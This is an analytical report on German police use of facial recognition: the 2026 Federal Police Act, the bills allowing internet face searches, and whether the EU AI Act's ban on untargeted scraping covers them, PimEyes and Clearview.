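Opponents took the Frankfurt system to court in December 2025. The Constitutional Court's number plate decisions left open whether the police may scan everyone's face in a busy district to find a few people, and the lawsuit raises that question. Any widening of the permitted purposes would also show first in Frankfurt, because the AI Act would let Hesse add drug trafficking to its list and the station district is the centre of the city's drug trade.

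The case from Ulm concerns the alleged misuse of a tool that police already had. *Kritik an Gesichtserkennung bei Demo-Teilnehmenden* (Rochel, 2026) reports that a police officer investigating pro-Palestinian activists allegedly used facial recognition to identify people at a demonstration who had nothing to do with the investigation. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a Berlin organisation that brings lawsuits to defend civil liberties, considers this unlawful and accuses the police of investigating *ins Blaue hinein* (without any concrete lead).

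If the allegation is true, it is the clearest German example of what Vieth-Ditlmann warned about, since the people identified had only attended a demonstration. The AI Act's ban on untargeted retrospective use is meant to prevent this, but it will not apply until December 2027. Supporters of limited use can reply that the officer would have broken existing rules, and that someone who ignores a narrow rule might ignore a ban as well. But under a complete ban the police would have no reason to own the software. Where some searches are legal, the software is already on the police computer, and an unlawful search looks much like a lawful one until someone checks the reason for it. Protection then depends on someone outside the unit reading the search logs.

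### The Federal Police Act of 2026

In July 2026 the coalition amended its bill to modernise the law governing the Federal Police, who are responsible for railways, airports and borders. The amended bill allows them to use live facial recognition at stations and other places within their jurisdiction in "special danger situations" (*besondere Gefahrenlagen*), according to taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026).

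Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Reform des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) reports that two earlier attempts to reform the law failed, the first in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, in 2021, and the second when the governing coalition collapsed in 2024. The third almost failed by accident because too few members of the Bundestag voted for it. The taz report of 11 July described the law as passed with the coalition's votes, but the bill needed a majority of all members, not just of those voting. The coalition had won 328 of the 630 seats in 2025, only 12 more than such a majority requires.

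The Bundestag repeated the final vote on 25 September 2026, by roll call and without debate, on the version amended by its interior committee (Hausding (2026), in *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*). This time the bill reached the required majority, according to ntv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026). The Bundesrat also consented, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026).

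"Special danger situations" could mean a bomb threat, but a police force could also apply the phrase to a football weekend or a large demonstration. The AI Act rules out the wider reading because the purposes and conditions in Article 5 bind the Federal Police whatever the German wording. Article 5(5) also requires national law to regulate in detail how police apply for approval and who supervises them, so a general reference to danger would not be enough.

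The vote shows that the political majority on this issue can change quickly. In their 2021 coalition agreement, the SPD, the Greens and the FDP wanted EU law to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces. Before the AI Act was adopted in 2024, the SPD's group in the Bundestag still wanted to use the leeway left to national law to protect people better against remote biometric identification. Two years later the SPD helped pass a law that uses that leeway to permit such identification. The new power covers the kinds of places that prompted the Gesichtserkennung Stoppen campaign in 2020.

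The open letter of March 2024, which AlgorithmWatch signed, warned that the Act's exceptions would invite governments across Europe to expand public surveillance (Humanistische Union). Germany previously had no federal power to use live identification and now has one, which the signatories can count as confirmation. Whether police will stretch that power is not yet known, and it would take several years of use to find out.

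The criticism that taz reported in July came from the opposition in the Bundestag, not from Vieth-Ditlmann. AlgorithmWatch's entry in the Lobbyregister, updated on 1 July, still called for a national ban. The AI Act should produce evidence on how the police use live identification, because it requires national regulators to report on it every year and the Commission to publish the combined figures. If the reports list each operation's length and purpose, they will show whether the exception stays narrow. Totals alone would not show this, because a two-hour search for a missing child would count the same as a month of scanning at a main station.

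## Whether police can search the internet for a face lawfully

So far, German police may compare a photograph of an unknown or wanted person only with pictures in their own databases, chiefly the national system INPOL. Two successive governments have tried to let them search the open internet as well. Opponents argue that such a search requires a database that EU law forbids.

### What the bills of 2024 and 2026 would allow

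The coalition of SPD, Greens and FDP drafted its security package within weeks of the August 2024 knife attack in Solingen. The Bundestag passed both parts on 18 October. On the same day the Bundesrat refused its consent to one of them, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2024), so the new search powers for police and prosecutors failed. The campaigners could hardly count this as a victory, because several states led by the CDU and CSU had found the package too weak.

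The other part became law, adding § 15b to the Asylum Act. This section lets the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees compare an asylum seeker's photograph with pictures on the internet. A later parliamentary question, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, argues that the office cannot apply § 15b without AI systems that the EU prohibits.

The CDU/CSU and SPD began again in 2025. In March 2026 the interior ministry (Bundesministerium des Innern) set out its version in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), and the justice ministry drafted the matching change to criminal procedure. The table is based on the summaries by AlgorithmWatch for 2024 and by Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann for 2026.

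| Who may search | 2024 bills | March 2026 drafts | Purpose in the 2026 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) | § 10b BKA Act (failed) | § 9a BKA Act | identify or locate people, establish facts, find links between offences or dangers |
| BKA, to avert dangers | §§ 39a and 63b BKA Act (failed) | § 63b BKA Act | avert dangers |
| Federal Police | § 34b Federal Police Act (failed) | § 58a Federal Police Act | avert dangers |
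| Prosecutors and investigators | § 98d Code of Criminal Procedure (failed) | § 98d Code of Criminal Procedure | establish facts, identify or locate an accused person or a witness |
| Migration office | § 15b Asylum Act (in force) | § 15b Asylum Act, revised | establish the identity or nationality of a foreigner without a valid passport |

The government presented its plans in late April, and the Bundestag first debated them on 8 July, as dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026) reported. On 21 September the interior committee heard eight experts on the three bills. News reports since then mention no final vote. Parliament passed a Federal Police law on 25 September, but that is a separate reform.

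### The government's defence

The justice ministry presents the search as a faster version of the manual search for a face in public pictures that officers may already do. Zukas (2026), in *Germany Is Building the Biometric Dragnet the EU Explicitly Banned*, an article on a VPN company's blog, summarises the limits the ministry points to. Police would search only data that already exists and would build no new "super-database". They could not match faces on live webcams, and a prosecutor would have to order each search. The offence would have to be of considerable importance, with the wiretapping catalogue in § 100a as the reference. Authorities would have to delete the data immediately after the comparison unless it produced a concrete lead.

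Police representatives supported the bills at the September hearing. Köver (2026) reports in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* that Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP said the draft clearly separates public data from protected private communication, and authorities could retrieve sensitive data only for a specific reason. Martina Link, vice-president of the BKA, called the powers up to date and praised their "technology-neutral" wording.

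Some of these limits are meaningful. A ban on live matching rules out following someone through a city by webcam, and requiring an order for each case creates a record. But not all of the package is limited to serious cases. The migration office can search for someone's face because they have no passport, without suspecting them of an offence, and police can search for witnesses, who have usually done nothing wrong.

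The comparison with manual work is also weak. An officer who looked at one picture a second, without sleeping, would need about 317 years to get through ten billion. The coalition made the same point in legal terms in its September 2024 statement, which called AI-based analysis of biometric data a separate technical procedure, not an aid to manual work.

People also haven't agreed to a search just because a picture of them is online. Many didn't upload it, and some don't know it exists. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, or GFF, says a search could turn up sexualised deepfakes, intimate pictures published without consent and material from dating platforms. An investigator who wanted only the name of a witness might find all of these.

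Zukas also reports that Vieth-Ditlmann called the ministry's restrictions a farce, but doesn't say where. The statement Vieth-Ditlmann signed with Sombetzki in April 2026 gives reasons for such a verdict, mostly concerning the promise to build no database.

### Why a search needs an index

Writing for the coalition in September 2024, Vieth-Ditlmann based the case under EU law on the claim that searching for a face requires AI, because only AI systems can extract templates from pictures. As support, he cited the government's statement in the explanatory notes to the bill that the migration office would follow the AI Act's rules on human oversight, which would make no sense if the office used no AI.

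This left a gap in the argument, because Article 5(1)(e) covers building a database, not searching for a face. The 2026 statement fills it with the claim that nobody can usefully search the internet for a face without such a database. It relies on a report AlgorithmWatch commissioned from Dirk Lewandowski, a Hamburg professor who specialises in search engines.

Lewandowski (2025), in *Braucht die Polizei eine Datenbank zum biometrischen Abgleich?*, explains that a search engine searches its own copy of the web rather than the live web. A program called a crawler follows links from page to page and downloads what it finds. Other software processes the copies and enters them in an index, like the index of a book, and the search engine uses only this index to answer queries. A face search engine works the same way, except that its index contains templates and the addresses of the pictures.

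Lewandowski then examines ways to search without a stored collection. The obvious one is to start crawling the web only when the police submit a photograph. The crawler downloads a picture, computes its template, compares it with the suspect's, deletes it and moves on to the next. He accepts that this would work in theory but estimates it would take months or years, by which time the web would have changed so much that the search would have to start again.

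A rough calculation shows where the difficulty lies. Google's image search already covered more than ten billion pictures in 2010. If computing and comparing one template takes a hundredth of a second, then

10,000,000,000 × 0.01 s = 100,000,000 s ≈ 3.2 years

on one processor. A thousand processors would need about 28 hours, and Lewandowski himself notes that the big search engines run thousands of machines in parallel. Computing time alone would therefore not stop a determined state. Fetching the pictures is harder. If a platform with a billion public pictures tolerated one request a second, downloading them all would take nearly 32 years, and Lewandowski expects many sites to lock out a crawler that behaved like this. The police would also have to repeat the exercise for every new case.

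An index only has to be built once. Ten billion face templates of 512 numbers each take up roughly 20 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks, and software can search them in seconds.

The shortcuts work little better. Few platforms offer an interface for automated queries, and those that do restrict what users may retrieve. Police could also send the photograph to an ordinary image search engine and compare it only with the results. When Lewandowski tried this with a black-and-white portrait, Bing and Google returned black-and-white portraits of other people in a similar pose, because these engines match colours and shapes rather than faces.

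He doesn't discuss a design in which police crawl the internet continuously, compare each picture with the templates of everyone they are looking for, and keep only the matches. They would then store a list of wanted people but no collection of strangers. Such a system would miss pictures it had processed before a person joined the list, and websites could still block it. The database argument would not apply to it, but the constitutional objection about how many people the search affects would be stronger, because the system would constantly scan everyone's face.

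### What the ban on scraping covers

The Bundestag's research service checked Lewandowski's findings for a member of parliament. In Deutscher Bundestag's *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026), it reports that three other experts agreed with him on all the main points. A systematic search without some form of lasting storage is not practical now or in the near future. The service added that police may tolerate a slower, less complete search than a consumer would, especially if other clues have already narrowed the field, but it did not consult anyone from the police on this.

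Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann cite this analysis to support their technical claim. They don't mention that, in the same analysis, the service calls the legal conclusion in Lewandowski's report too sweeping. The service instead tests the government's plans against each condition in Article 5(1)(e).

AlgorithmWatch's argument about the database is well supported. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a facial recognition database can be temporary, so a collection that police delete after each search would still count as one. Requiring police to delete the data limits how long strangers' templates exist, but it doesn't make an unlawful collection lawful.

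Researchers at the Deutscher Bundestag are less certain that such a search requires AI. Ordinary programs can collect pictures from websites, and they point out that older methods can extract facial features without AI. If police used only conventional software, the AI Act would not prohibit the search.

This loophole is limited in practice because the older methods work poorly on everyday photographs. On a standard test of news pictures, the 1991 "eigenfaces" method correctly judged whether two pictures showed the same person about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Neural networks passed 99 percent on that test more than ten years ago, so police who wanted usable results would choose them.

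They might still argue that a conventional crawler did the scraping and that AI was used only afterwards. But the research service also cites the legal commentator Christiane Wendehorst's view that photographs become a facial recognition database only when software adds templates, and at that point an AI system is helping to create it. The narrower reading would leave almost nothing prohibited, since commercial face search engines can use ordinary crawlers too. A court would have good reason to reject it, although the EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the provision.

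The word "untargeted" is the more serious weakness. The Commission compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much as possible without aiming at particular people. It considers collecting pictures of a group defined in advance to be targeted, and so outside the prohibition. Wendehorst objects that a group can be so large and vague that the scraping is still untargeted. The research service concludes that a new database for each suspected offence, tailored to a particular group, would be lawful under Article 5(1)(e).

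Suppose investigators have a picture of an attacker at a football match and download 50,000 photographs from the two teams' fan websites. At one picture a second, the download takes 14 hours, and the comparison takes a few minutes. Lewandowski would call the result a database, but the scraping looks targeted. He objects that searching only selected sites lowers the chance of a match and that the large platforms hold billions of pictures, but these objections have little force for a search this small.

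The database argument thus works against a search of the whole web but does little against a search of a few named sources, although Vieth-Ditlmann wants to prohibit both. This gap helps supporters of the bills only to a limited extent. In the Klette case, which they often cite, the pictures were on the website of a Berlin capoeira club, where nobody would have searched without already knowing where to look. A commercial engine found her because it had collected faces indiscriminately.

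The prohibition also doesn't cover voices, which both the 2024 and 2026 proposals include. It would not stop the BKA from building an index of voices from podcasts and videos, although data protection law and the constitution would still apply. The research service takes the Act's exemption for national security to include countering terrorism. The current bills don't qualify for the exemption because they also cover ordinary offences, witnesses and asylum seekers, but a law limited to terrorism cases might.

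Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann say that a lawful bill would have to rule out building such a database with AI. This is more than EU law requires. The AI Act binds German authorities whether or not a German statute repeats it, so the bills could pass and comply with EU law but still leave the police no lawful way to search the whole web. An explicit exclusion would at least force the government to explain how it expects the search to work. The research service found the earlier drafts too vague to check in detail.

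### Using a database that someone else has built

The 2026 drafts allow an authority that cannot carry out the comparison itself to send the data to public bodies or private companies, in Germany or abroad, including outside the EU. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann suspect that the ministries added this permission because they knew deleting everything after each search would make the search useless. The German authority can then delete its copy while the company keeps its index.

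Link confirmed part of this at the hearing. Köver reports her saying that police could use outside providers such as PimEyes, the commercial search engine that found Klette. Link said the advantage was that the authorities would not have to collect and store public pictures themselves, which the AI Act forbids. The promise of "no new database" is therefore literally true, because police would be using a provider's existing database.

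PimEyes advertised a collection of 900 million pictures of people in 2020. According to Lewandowski, Clearview AI, an American company that offers face searches to police, claims to have more than 60 billion.

Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann object that a state bound by the rule of law may not use an unlawful service. The AI Act partly supports them, since Article 5(1)(e) also forbids the "use" of AI systems that create or expand such databases, and the Act applies to foreign providers whose results are used in the EU. If the same system keeps collecting faces and answers queries, a police query is arguably a use of it. A company might respond by separating collection from search, or by no longer adding to a collection it had finished before the prohibition took effect in February 2025.

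German investigators could ask police outside the EU to run the search. The Act exempts authorities there that use AI under agreements on police or judicial cooperation, provided that their country offers adequate safeguards. The drafts expressly allow German investigators to send data to public bodies abroad.

Data protection law offers a more secure objection, because it doesn't depend on whether the scraping was "untargeted" or involved AI. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann list five fines against Clearview:

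- Netherlands: 30.5 million euros
- France: 20 million euros
- Greece: 20 million euros
- Italy: 20 million euros
- United Kingdom: 7.5 million pounds

The list doesn't make clear that the British fine was still unresolved in October 2025. A tribunal had overturned it in 2023, ruling that Clearview's work for foreign police lay outside the regulator's jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal disagreed that October and sent the case back. No court is known to have set aside the four EU fines, which total 90.5 million euros, though the authorities have had great difficulty enforcing them against Clearview, which has no office in the EU.

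Police who use such a service can break the law themselves. In 2021 the Swedish data protection authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor because officers had used Clearview without a sufficient legal basis. The German bills would give police a basis in national law, which the Swedish officers lacked, but EU law would still require the search to be strictly necessary. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann also doubt that German authorities could make sure a company abroad had deleted the photograph they sent.

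The government relies on earlier rulings about video surveillance and number plates. At the hearing, Markus Löffelmann, a professor at the federal university for public administration, objected on constitutional grounds that these rulings cannot simply be applied to a search that affects more sensitive data. He also considered the bills' thresholds and procedural safeguards insufficient. Apart from the police representatives, almost all the experts wanted changes, and some wanted the new powers deleted. The parliament's summary, Deutscher Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026), describes views ranging from approval to complete rejection.

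PimEyes remains online. Köver (2026) reports in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* that a subscription costs German users 32.90 euros a month and allows up to 75 searches a day. No German agency could enforce the prohibition on scraping until summer 2026, when a new law gave the task to the Bundesnetzagentur. By October the agency had received one complaint about PimEyes. It can investigate without a complaint, but it declined to say whether it was doing so.

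Köver considers it very likely that PimEyes uses the prohibited technology, though no authority has decided this. A finding against PimEyes would rule out the provider that Link named as an example. Without such a finding, the BKA could become a customer of a service that another federal authority may have a duty to stop.
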